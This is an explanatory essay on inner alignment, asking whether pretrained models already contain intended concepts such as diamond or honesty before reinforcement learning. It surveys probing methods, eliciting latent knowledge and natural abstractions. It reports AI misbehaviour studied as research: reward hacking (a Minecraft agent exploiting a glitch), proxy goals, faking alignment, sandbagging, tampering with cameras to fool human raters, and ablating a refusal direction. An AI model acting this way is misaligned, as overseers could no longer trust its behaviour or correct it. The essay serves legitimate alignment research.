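# Are the intended concepts already there before reinforcement learning? Pretraining, proxy goals and inner alignment

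## What is the question, and what background does it need?

Inner alignment is the problem of making the goal a trained AI system pursues match the objective its developers trained it on. A common toy example is a robot that gets reward for walking up to diamonds. After enough training it does this reliably, and its trainers would like to conclude that its goal is to reach diamonds. But if every diamond in the training rooms glittered, a robot that heads for anything shiny would have behaved the same way and earned the same reward. So would a robot that acts only to increase its reward counter. These robots would behave differently in a room with a dull uncut diamond, a crystal chandelier and an unlocked reward counter. The one seeking diamonds would go to the diamond, the one seeking shiny things would go to the chandelier, and the one seeking reward would go to the counter.

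Developers now train most advanced AI systems first on prediction and then on reward. By the time reward training starts, the network has already processed an enormous amount of text or video, some of it about diamonds, so it may already have a concept of diamond that reward training could use. The questions are whether it does, whether a robot with that concept is more likely to end up seeking diamonds than shiny things, and what happens if the concept is present but weak. Diamonds stand in here for the things trainers actually want, such as honesty, which are much harder to define.

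The choice of diamonds goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. His *Diamond maximizer* (2015) posed the problem of describing a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible, given more computing power than any real machine could have. The amount of diamond can be defined precisely as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky argued that the problem is extremely hard even with this definition, so the lack of a similar definition for human values is not the only reason AI alignment is hard. One reason the diamond problem is hard is that the program cannot know in advance which physical laws govern its world, and it still has to identify diamond in whatever model of that world it ends up with.

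The robot came later. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner replaced the idealized program with a neural network that learns by ordinary methods, and asked only for a system that makes lots of diamonds, not one that maximizes them. Nobody writes down what a diamond is in Turner's version, so the network has to learn the concept itself.

### Prediction, then reward

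Self-supervised pretraining comes first. The developer hides part of the data, the network predicts the hidden part, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make its predictions slightly better. For a language model, the hidden part is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For a video model, it can be the next frame. This stage uses no reward or human labels, because the hidden part is itself the correct answer. A language model fresh from this stage is called a base model, and it continues text. Given the first half of a jeweller's catalogue, it will produce a plausible second half.

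Many developers then add midtraining, a late stage of training on selected documents. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the data changes, as *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) explains. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and posttraining, typically with less data than pretraining and more than posttraining.

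Midtraining uses less data than pretraining, but the amount can still be large. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA midtrained a single model on up to 500 billion tokens. About 41% of the mix was proposed code changes with the discussion around them, 20% was whole software repositories, and another 20% repeated material from pretraining. A further 10% was records of AI agents using tools, testing changes and recovering from failures. Pretraining data usually contain almost no such records. So before a model receives its first reward, it can already have learned, purely through prediction, what AI agents tend to do when they have a task.

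Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next, in which the model imitates good responses to instructions. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model acts, something scores the result, and the training algorithm makes well-scored behaviour more likely. The score might come from a test that code has to pass, from a second network that predicts human ratings, or, for the robot, from a sensor beside the diamond. Because the training data are now the model's own actions, RL has no direct way to strengthen behaviour the model never tries.

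The most common kind of update is the policy gradient. Take a network that gives each available action a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a standard function, the softmax. On average, one update then changes the score of an action *a* like this:

change in score(*a*) ∝ probability(*a*) × (reward(*a*) − average reward)

The bracket is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it does than the model's current average. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) contains a short proof. Each time the model samples an action, the update raises that action's score by its advantage, then lowers every action's score by the same advantage times the probability of the action being lowered. Advantages average out to zero, so the lowering cancels over many samples, and each action's score changes by its advantage in proportion to how often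 the model samples it.

Suppose the robot approaches the diamond with probability 0.2, stands still with probability 0.3 and turns away with probability 0.5. Approaching earns a reward of 1 and the other actions earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.2. Approaching then gets a push of 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16, standing still gets −0.06 and turning away gets −0.10. If the probability of approaching were only 0.01, its push would be about 0.01, roughly sixteen times weaker for the same reward.

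The formula has terms for the action and the reward, but none for the reason behind the action. In a real network, the scores come from shared weights, and many different changes to those weights would make "approach" score higher in front of a glittering diamond. One change strengthens a link to "approach" from the network's representation of diamonds, and another strengthens a link from its representation of shiny things. Geodesic is a research group that studies what models bring into RL. Its *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) makes the general point that reward functions mostly do not depend on a model's internals, so several internal routes to the same behaviour can earn the same reward.

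### Inner and outer alignment

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper distinguishes the base objective, which training uses, from the mesa-objective, which is the objective, if any, that the resulting network pursues ("mesa" is Greek for below, as the opposite of "meta"). Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the trainers want, and inner alignment is the problem of making the network's goal match the training objective. The diamond robot has an outer alignment problem if its sensor gives reward for cut glass, and an inner alignment problem if the sensor is flawless but the robot learns to pursue shiny things anyway.

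Hubinger and colleagues defined inner alignment narrowly. For them, only an optimizer has a mesa-objective, and an optimizer is a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. Later authors loosened this requirement. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes inner alignment as the problem of ensuring that a system learns desirable internally represented goals. A system has an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Jan Leike's *What is inner alignment?* describes the problem in machine learning terms, as an implicit, learned reward function that fails to match the desired one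 on new tasks.

A proxy is something that goes together with the intended concept during training but not everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go for the red objects instead. They also imagine a cleaning robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well until it finds that it can vacuum the soil in a potted plant instead.

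Choosing training data more carefully does not always rule out a proxy goal. In another of their examples, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, the lamp lights ten seconds later, and the reward depends only on the lamp. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light rather than the press, so its timing contains enough information to tell the two goals apart, but training selects on behaviour, which is the same for both agents.

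Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. The best known is an agent in the video game CoinRun that learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the term more strictly than "it learned the wrong thing". The feedback during training must be correct, and the system's behaviour in the new situation must fit some goal other than the intended one. The system must also still be capable of achieving the intended goal there, which the paper takes to mean that a little tuning would get it to do so. For example, a diamond robot shows goal misgeneralization if it walks across an unfamiliar carpet to the chandelier, but not if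 it falls over on the carpet, which is a different kind of failure to generalize.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, so an observer can establish it without examining the network's internals. Their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Inner misalignment, in the 2019 sense, is a claim about the network's internals. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which is mostly harmless. Here, though, it can obscure the disputed question of whether the network lacked the intended concept or had it and used something else.

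A system can have both a flawed reward and a flaw in how its goal generalizes, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out. Ngo and colleagues describe three ways an unwanted goal can stay correlated with reward throughout training, and the diamond robot can illustrate all of them. The sensor may consistently reward cut glass. The goal may concern the feedback machinery itself, such as the number on the counter, which is correlated with reward almost by construction. Or the correlation may be an accident of the training rooms, as with shininess.

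### Why the order matters

In much of the older discussion, a learner acquires its concepts and its goals in the same process. Hubinger and colleagues used the analogy of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that care about food, comfort and company. Early humans could sense food and pain directly, but nothing they saw or heard would have let them infer that DNA exists. For them to care about their genes directly, evolution would have had to build in a model of DNA. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that a machine learning system would probably become competent at pursuing proxies first and come to pursue the real objective only later, if at all, because that requires extra machinery to connect the proxies to the objective.

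They considered another route, in which the network already has a model of the training objective and its goal comes to "point to" that model. In 2019, having such a model beforehand looked like a demanding condition, and they also worried that a system with one might pursue the objective only to appear aligned.

Pretraining on a large share of everything people have written changes the starting point for reinforcement learning (RL). In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, made an early case that a network could first learn to predict the world, including human values, and then score well in later training by using what it had already learned. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working. Two years later, Ngo and colleagues based their picture of how advanced AI would be developed on pretraining followed by RL. Language models are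 now usually trained in this order, although Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, have tried starting RL partway through pretraining.

A similar question arises about skills. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that we can't tell whether RL teaches a model new abilities or amplifies old ones without knowing what the base model could already do. It also treats midtraining as preparation for RL. Geodesic asks the same kind of question about motives, and calls the model that the earlier stages produce the "pre-RL alignment checkpoint".

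If the concept of diamond is already in place before reinforcement learning, reward only has to connect behaviour to it, not build it. But a network that learned about diamonds from human text also learned about gems, glitter and price tags, and quite possibly about robots that get reward for finding diamonds, so the proxies are already in place too.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

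People sometimes treat three claims as one when they say that a modern model already understands what its trainers want, so training will give it the same goals. Each claim can be true while the next is false.

One claim is that the model **represents the concept**, meaning that something inside the network corresponds to diamonds, as opposed to shiny objects or the word "diamond". A model can have this knowledge without being motivated by it, just as a museum guard can tell a diamond from a zircon without wanting either. Wentworth separates learning human values from pointing to them, and thinks the pointing is the hard part. Hubinger and colleagues draw a related distinction between a system that models the training objective and one that has internalized it.

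Another claim is that **reward attaches behaviour to that concept**. That would mean the robot walks forward because its network represents a diamond, and would not do so if that internal signal were absent and everything else in view stayed the same. A perfect training record cannot establish this, since the shiny-seeking robot has the same record. Testing it requires a way to separate diamonds from the features that usually accompany them, either in the room or inside the network.

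The remaining claim is that **the resulting goal holds in new situations**. A robot that pursued diamonds throughout training might still stop doing so later. It could have picked up other motives during training, and a new setting might activate them. Its concept of diamond could also shift as it keeps learning. Turner lists three separate open questions: whether the concept forms, whether the motive forms, and whether the motive survives. Turner expects the third to be the hardest, because the first two concern early training and researchers can check them in existing systems.

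## What would count as already containing the concept of a diamond?

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into activations, which are long lists of numbers, and any concept of diamond has to be some pattern in them. Saying that a network "has the concept" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that someone can read from the activations whether a diamond is present. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information, so that changing the pattern changes what the network does. A still stronger one is that the pattern picks out the right things in unfamiliar cases, such as a diamond that doesn't glitter. The sense that matters most for reward training is availability, which means that a little further training can make the network's behaviour depend on the pattern.

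### Reading a concept from the activations

The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations while leaving the network unchanged. For diamonds, they would show the network photographs with and without diamonds, record the activations **z** for each one, and look for weights **v** and an offset *b* such that

**z** · **v** + *b* > 0 for photographs with a diamond, and < 0 for the others.

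A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe also works on new photographs, the activations contain information that correlates with diamonds.

That may not mean much, because the pixels contain the same information, and a powerful enough probe could learn to recognize diamonds by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of a language model called ELMo. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those. ELMo could not have learned the random labels from ordinary text, so a probe that predicts them correctly has presumably memorized them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small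 neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, is 26 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the neural one, so the neural probe's high score on the real labels is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Researchers still use the measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, treats low selectivity as a sign that nobody can tell what a probe has picked up. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the measure's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. One probe in the paper got 74% of random labels right and so appeared to be the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

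Random labels also don't reveal whether a probe is detecting the wrong feature. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to detect horses from an image classifier's activations, then collected photographs without horses that the probe had classified as horses. They trained a new probe using only these false positives as its "horse" examples. Across 148 concepts, probes built this way averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concept, against 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also had similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). By comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets, which are often in the same room, had a similarity of only 0.44 with each other. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy therefore seems to come from whatever usually accompanies the concept.

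If researchers suspect that a probe is detecting a correlate instead of the intended concept, they can design a control for that correlate. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and the real probes beat them in all 50 comparisons. The equivalent for diamonds would be to shuffle labels among photographs with the same amount of glitter, though researchers can only control this way for correlates they have thought of.

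### A probe that scores 99%

Suppose a diamond probe scores 99% on ordinary photographs, half of them showing cut diamonds and the rest showing chairs, pebbles and coloured stones. The researchers then try three kinds of photograph that were not in the training set. Some show cubic zirconia, a cheap synthetic crystal that passes for diamond. Others show uncut diamonds, which can look like cloudy pebbles, and the rest show a room with no stone in it but a poster of a cut diamond on the wall. The probe is supposed to detect whether there is a diamond in the room. Its answers suggest which concept it has found:

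| What the probe has found | Cubic zirconia | Uncut diamond | Poster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond in the room | no | yes | no |
| A cut diamond in the room | no | no | no |
| A clear, cut stone in the room | yes | no | no |
| Anything that looks like a cut diamond | yes | no | yes |
| Anything to do with diamonds | no | yes | yes |

All five concepts give the same answers on the original photographs, so the 99% score doesn't show which one the probe tracks. Adding a few hard cases to the test set would barely help. If one photograph in a hundred is a hard case, a probe that gets every hard case wrong and everything else right still scores 99%.

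The photographs also have to contain enough evidence for a correct answer. A good cubic zirconia can look just like a diamond in a photograph, even to a gemmologist. Diamond conducts heat far better than cubic zirconia, so the researchers could include the reading from a jeweller's heat tester in the picture. If the probe still classifies the stone as a diamond despite a reading that rules out diamond, that is better evidence of a wrong concept. But the probe tests only one direction in the activations, and another direction in the same network may separate the two stones.

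### Use, and use of the wrong thing

A network can carry information that it never uses. To find out whether it uses the diamond direction, researchers keep the photograph the same, remove or add activation along that direction, and watch the output. If the robot from the opening example stops approaching the diamond when they remove the direction, something along that direction was contributing to its approach.

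The best direction for reading a concept may not be the one that matters for behaviour. A simple way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses this direction rather than one from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a classifier, because it is more causally involved in what the model outputs. But the paper uses a corrected version to measure how accurately a probe classifies examples.

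Some researchers use attribution scores instead of intervening. These scores estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim, who helped develop several such methods, says that a score of zero does not show that a network ignores a feature. When Kim and colleagues randomized a trained network's weights, the resulting explanations looked virtually the same as before. Kim recommends the simpler method of varying a feature and measuring how the output changes.

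A successful intervention still doesn't show that the network has the right concept. If the robot approaches anything that glitters, removing its glitter direction will also stop it from approaching diamonds. The researchers would have found a representation that the robot uses, but it would represent glitter rather than diamonds. They need to test with the zirconia, the uncut stone and the poster here as well.

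### Why an accurate concept may be hard to use

Even a representation that gets all the hard cases right may have little effect on what further training produces. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) examines one reason. It finds that a classifier separating two groups by the widest possible margin relies more on features along which the activations vary a lot.

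A small calculation shows how strong this can be. Suppose a network has a glitter feature that is +10 or −10 and a perfectly accurate diamond feature that is +1 or −1, and the two always agree in training. The classifier adds them up with a weight on each, and uses the smallest weights (by sum of squares) that give every diamond a score of at least 1. These are 10/101 for glitter and 1/101 for diamond, so glitter supplies about 99% of the score. For an uncut diamond, with glitter at −10 and diamond at +1, the score is

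(10/101) × (−10) + (1/101) × 1 = −99/101,

and the classifier rejects it with confidence, although the correct answer was sitting in the activations. If both features had the same scale, each would get a weight of ½, and the uncut diamond would score exactly zero. The paper's remedy, whitening, rescales the features and removes correlations between them before fitting the classifier. In its experiments, this often made classifiers considerably less reliant on misleading features.

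Something similar happens with more abstract concepts such as deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained probes to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then tested them on insider trading and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The researchers searched the activations for parts that would carry over to the new settings, and found sets of 8 to 15 components on which a probe trained only on role-play did nearly as well as one trained on the new setting itself. But the search needed labelled examples from the new settings. The role-play data contained information that generalized, but ordinary training on that data could not reliably identify it.

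A test of availability therefore has to limit the further training. Researchers could give the network a small, fixed number of examples in which diamonds and glitter appear together, then see which one its behaviour follows when the two are separated. Researchers have to choose how much training to allow, so availability is a matter of degree. A concept can also be available before the network uses it, since a feature that doesn't currently affect behaviour may be easy to connect to an action.

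Kim and colleagues ran a related test on AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They extracted candidate concepts from it and kept only those they could teach to another AI system. They trained the second system on positions that illustrated a concept, then checked whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in positions it had never seen. This filtering removed 96% of the candidates. Because the second system was a different network, the experiment doesn't directly measure how available the concepts were inside AlphaZero, but it does show that few candidates pass a test of usefulness in new cases.

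Another approach is to let a probe form its own categories instead of giving it labels for the concept. *Asking without Telling* (2020) argues that if these categories match a familiar concept, the concept is probably prominent in the network. The method can miss structure, so a concept may be prominent even if no category matches it.

### The diamond and the picture of the diamond

It's much harder to separate a concept of diamond from a concept of *what people would take to be a diamond* than to tell a diamond from a poster, because people supply the labels.

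*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others produce an equally good video by replacing it with a convincing fake or tampering with the camera. To forecast the video correctly in those cases, the predictor has to account for the fake or the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, and in that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone.

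The obvious way to get at this knowledge is to train a reporter, in effect a probe that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the answers in simple cases, where they can follow everything that happens. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's own description of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks for the diamond among those points and reports whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. Both give correct answers in all the simple cases, so the training data can't favour the translator. If the labellers make a mistake, the data favour the simulator, which would make the same mistake.

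Better labels rule out some faulty reporters, but not all. Suppose the people who plan the tampering also label the videos, since they know about tricks that a viewer would miss. A reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer would get some answers wrong. But one that simulates an extremely careful viewer, who checks for every trick a human could have planned, would still match all the labels. It would fail only when the AI did something that no human could have worked out from the video.

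Christiano and colleagues deliberately stick to clear cases. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, the diamond is gone. But if someone replaces its carbon atoms with other carbon atoms one at a time over many years, it's debatable whether anything has been stolen. A network can have a good concept of a diamond without a firm answer to that question.

The underlying difficulty is ontology identification. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and the task is to find what corresponds to a human concept in a model whose ontology may be very different from a human's. Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer faced the same task under unknown physics. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the vault report, describes mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. The report relies on there being a correct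 translation, but Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what it should be or why one should exist.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth describes a closely related puzzle. The owner of the vault wants the diamond to be there, not merely to see it on camera. So people care about latent variables, which they infer using their model of the world, rather than about their sense data. Those variables belong to the person's model and may not correspond to anything outside it. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, for example, but an AI with an accurate model of the world will have no variable for ghosts' happiness. If the AI adopts the person's model instead, its predictions may be wrong. An AI is more likely to have a variable for trees, because they form a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tree tells you something about the others. Even an alien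 would have reason to notice that pattern. Diamonds seem to be like trees in this respect.

### Would any good learner form the concept?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is Wentworth's attempt to turn the point about trees into a general theory. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separate two of its claims in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), the main published critique. One is that many different learners, including humans and neural networks, form similar concepts because of how the world is structured. The other is that these concepts summarize redundant information, which is information found in many separate parts of a system.

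Wentworth's standard example is a rotating gear. You can work out how fast it is turning from the average motion of the atoms in any small patch, but the exact jiggling of one atom reveals nothing useful about a patch on the other side. Physical influences mostly travel through intermediate steps, and noise and chaos destroy most of the detail along the way. Only a short summary, such as the speed of rotation, still matters at a distance. Learners that only encounter the gear from a distance have little else to learn about it, so they should end up with similar summaries.

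The telephone theorem makes part of this precise. It concerns a chain of variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The information that Xₙ carries about X₁ can't increase as *n* grows, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along the chain, almost all of the remaining information passes intact from each step to the next. Wentworth concludes that in the long run information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, and that only quantities that are exactly equal in different parts of the system can conserve it.

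Diamond looks like a good candidate for such a concept. Every piece of diamond has the same arrangement of carbon atoms, which affects what it scratches, how it conducts heat, how it bends light and what a jeweller will pay for it. A network that has to predict videos and text about these effects would do better if it inferred their common cause. But the hypothesis also predicts concepts of glitter, gemstones and cameras, since those have effects at a distance too. It therefore gives a reason to expect the intended concept alongside competing ones.

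In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and David Lorell connect the idea to translation between ontologies. They look for a variable that an observer can recover from different parts of a system, and that leaves those parts independent once its value is known. Being diamond roughly fits, because a chip from either end of the stone is enough to identify the material, and once you know the material, you can learn very little about one chip from the remaining details of the other. Wentworth and Lorell argue that exactly these variables guarantee translation between two models. They also note that such a variable doesn't always exist, and that the interesting examples usually satisfy the conditions only approximately.

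Chan, Lang and Jenner find the general picture plausible but think the theorems do little to support it. One problem is that the theorems concern the amount of information, not how a network encodes it. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so their output can contain all the information in the input without anyone being able to read it. A network could likewise contain complete information about diamonds in a form that no probe could find and no further training could use.

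The definitions also depend on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, because knowing where one is tells you which side the other is on. Physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, and in the critics' example those two quantities share no information. Another difficulty is that the telephone theorem is about the limit of infinite distance, whereas most concepts that people care about, such as the speed of a gear, matter only at much shorter distances.

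Other central claims were not proved: that different learners would converge on the same abstractions, that the summaries would be short, and that natural abstractions are distinct from one another. A gear's temperature and its speed of rotation are both redundant information, but so is any weighted mixture of the two. By the same reasoning, the mathematics does not rule out a learner whose basic concept is a blend of diamond and glitter.

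Wentworth accepted most of these criticisms, including those about encoding and infinite distance, and was already working on both. He disputed the criticism about choice of description, arguing that physical influences are local and that this favours some ways of dividing up the world over others. Chan, Lang and Jenner would rather settle most of the hypothesis's claims by looking at what trained networks learn.

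## Do pretrained models contain the concepts their trainers would want to use?

Researchers have trained AI agents to find diamonds, but only in the video game Minecraft. A player starts with nothing and must make wooden, stone and iron tools in turn before mining a diamond. The whole process takes experienced players about 20 minutes. For concepts such as truth and harm, the evidence comes from language models, where researchers can compare a base model with its finished version. Most of these studies test only one or two of the four senses of having a concept: readable, used, right in unfamiliar cases, and available to further training.

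### Diamonds in Minecraft

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained an agent on about 70,000 hours of gameplay video from the web. The videos didn't record which keys the players pressed, so the team paid people to play while it logged their inputs, and trained a separate network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer the inputs from the picture. With the web videos labelled this way, the agent learned to predict what a player would do next.

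The team next used RL to teach VPT to make a diamond pickaxe, with a reward for each item along the way. An agent with random starting weights received almost no reward. It never learned to reliably collect a single log, which takes 60 attack actions in a row even when the agent is already facing a tree. The pretrained agent learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces. With extra imitation training on early-game videos before RL, it collected diamonds in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 15% for human players with the same goal.

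This is evidence that pretraining makes things available to reinforcement learning, but those things are skills rather than concepts. Pretraining greatly widened the range of behaviors VPT tried, and so the range that reward could strengthen. The version without the extra imitation training never learned to smelt iron, probably because it was too unlikely to try, even though its pretraining videos included players doing so. VPT's play stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but later snapshots kept gaining more from the same fine-tuning, so skills were becoming more available even when the agent's own play didn't show it.

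An agent could collect diamonds without any concept of them by digging to the right depth, tunneling the way players do, and mining whatever looks different from plain stone. Success at the task also doesn't show that pretraining supplied a concept, because an agent can learn the task without pretraining. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the agent Dreamer learned to collect diamonds from scratch, with no human data.

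At least one of VPT's visual concepts fails in unfamiliar cases. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretability in Action* that if a villager in brown clothes stands still under green leaves, VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk and punches the villager to death. Pretraining on human play also didn't stop VPT from pursuing a proxy. Players make crafting tables to use them, but according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the agent found a glitch that triggered the reward for making a table without producing a working one.

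Dreamer 4 comes closer to testing what prediction alone provides, because its main network learned to predict video frames as well as actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, pretrained it on 2,541 hours of recorded play. They then trained it to imitate players' actions and predict rewards, and ran RL last, entirely inside the video the network predicted. It found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, which it had never played.

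During RL, Hafner and colleagues kept the main network frozen and trained only small output networks on top of it. This is a fairly strict test of availability, because any features RL used must have existed already. But the middle stage had trained the main network to predict rewards for 20 tasks, using the game's own records of what players obtained, so the useful features may not have come from predicting video. During the final test, the agent also received a fixed series of task codes specifying which item to get next, so it didn't need a lasting goal of its own.

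Neither team looked for a diamond feature inside its network. To do so, they could edit the game so that diamond ore looked like another ore, then check which internal features and actions tracked the ore's appearance and which tracked its actual type.

### True and false statements

Honesty requires some way of telling true from false, and base models have one that works for simple statements. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and posttrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. (Posttraining is everything after prediction training, including supervised fine-tuning and RL.) They computed a truth direction by taking the difference between average activations on true statements and on false ones. The statements covered facts such as which country a city is in, who invented something, and what a Spanish word means in English.

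They took the direction from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. A probe built from the base Llama model classified 77% to 97% of the statements correctly, depending on the set. On the posttrained model, the same probe did about as well as one built from that model. It was never more than 2.3 points worse, and on translations it was 3.8 points better. Adding the base model's direction to the posttrained model's activations also switched its answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding the posttrained model's own direction.

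So researchers can read the truth direction, it affects the model's outputs, and it carries over to new topics. But because the statements are all simple and unambiguous, the truth always matches what well-informed people believe, and a human simulator, like the faulty reporter in the vault example, would pass too. A truth direction also isn't the same as honesty, since a base model needs to keep track of what is true even when it is predicting a liar's next words.

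Du and colleagues found that factual knowledge also mostly survives posttraining. Transplanting activations for a fact from the base model into the posttrained one almost always worked, but transplanting them in the other direction often failed. This suggests that posttraining kept the old representations and developed new ones.

### Harm and refusal

Base models begin to separate moral from neutral language very early in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) follows OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, through its first 36,000 training steps. After only 1,000 steps, a probe could tell moral from neutral sentences that differed by one word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted", with 76% accuracy. The probe may have detected only vocabulary. When the moral meaning depended on how the words combined, probes succeeded only after about 5,000 steps.

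The researchers trained a probe on the finished model using three kinds of sentence construction, then tested it on a fourth. It scored 85%, almost the same as on familiar constructions, while a classifier that ignored word order scored 60%. This tested the probe on unfamiliar grammar but not on an unfamiliar moral question.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for five moral foundations, a classification from psychology that includes care, fairness and loyalty. It reports finding all five in each of seven base models, and concludes that posttraining rewires this structure instead of creating it. However, its test for a foundation was weak, requiring, among other things, an AUC above 0.55. AUC is the chance that a random example of the concept scores higher than a random non-example, so guessing gives 0.5.

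Finding separate directions for separate values is also weaker evidence of learned concepts than it may seem. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that probe directions for six moral foundations are nearly at right angles in OLMo-2 1B before training, because random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space almost always are. Training made the directions overlap more, with their average cosine similarity reaching 0.29 by step 36,000, close to the finished model's value of about 0.26. The researchers interpret this overlap as a shared sense that something is morally relevant, which forms early and changes little afterwards.

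A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it. Like earlier work, *HARC* (2026) extracts two different directions from posttrained models, one for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request and one for refusal just after the request ends. Removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing harmful requests.

It is less clear how much of refusal comes from pretraining. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. A steering direction from a chat model could also switch refusal on and off in the corresponding base model. For Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, two of the model families studied, the paper concluded that chat training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has.

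But a base model's training data can include text generated by other models. A commenter on the post pointed out that neither of those models was trained on unfiltered web text, and that web text since late 2022 includes ChatGPT's refusals. Kissane and colleagues did not find the same strengthening in LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT. Some base models may therefore have learned refusal from the output of an earlier assistant, which had learned it through posttraining.

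The experiments by Du and colleagues also suggest that posttraining changes how a model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth. Posttrained Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the direction found in the base model only cut it to 95%.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, searched directly for features that appear only after posttraining. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, which learns a single list of features from both models and gives each feature a direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the base model has zero length, posttraining seems to have created that feature.

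The standard way of training crosscoders often makes features look specific to the chat model when they aren't. It penalizes long directions, so it can shrink a weak but real direction in the base model to nothing. A feature can also look specific to the chat model when the base model encodes the same thing as a combination of other features. Minder and colleagues used a training rule that mostly avoids these errors, and still found features specific to the chat model. Some respond to requests for harmful instructions, and others to false claims by the user. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, and its response to "When were you scared?" is more than three times as strong as its response to "When are people scared?"

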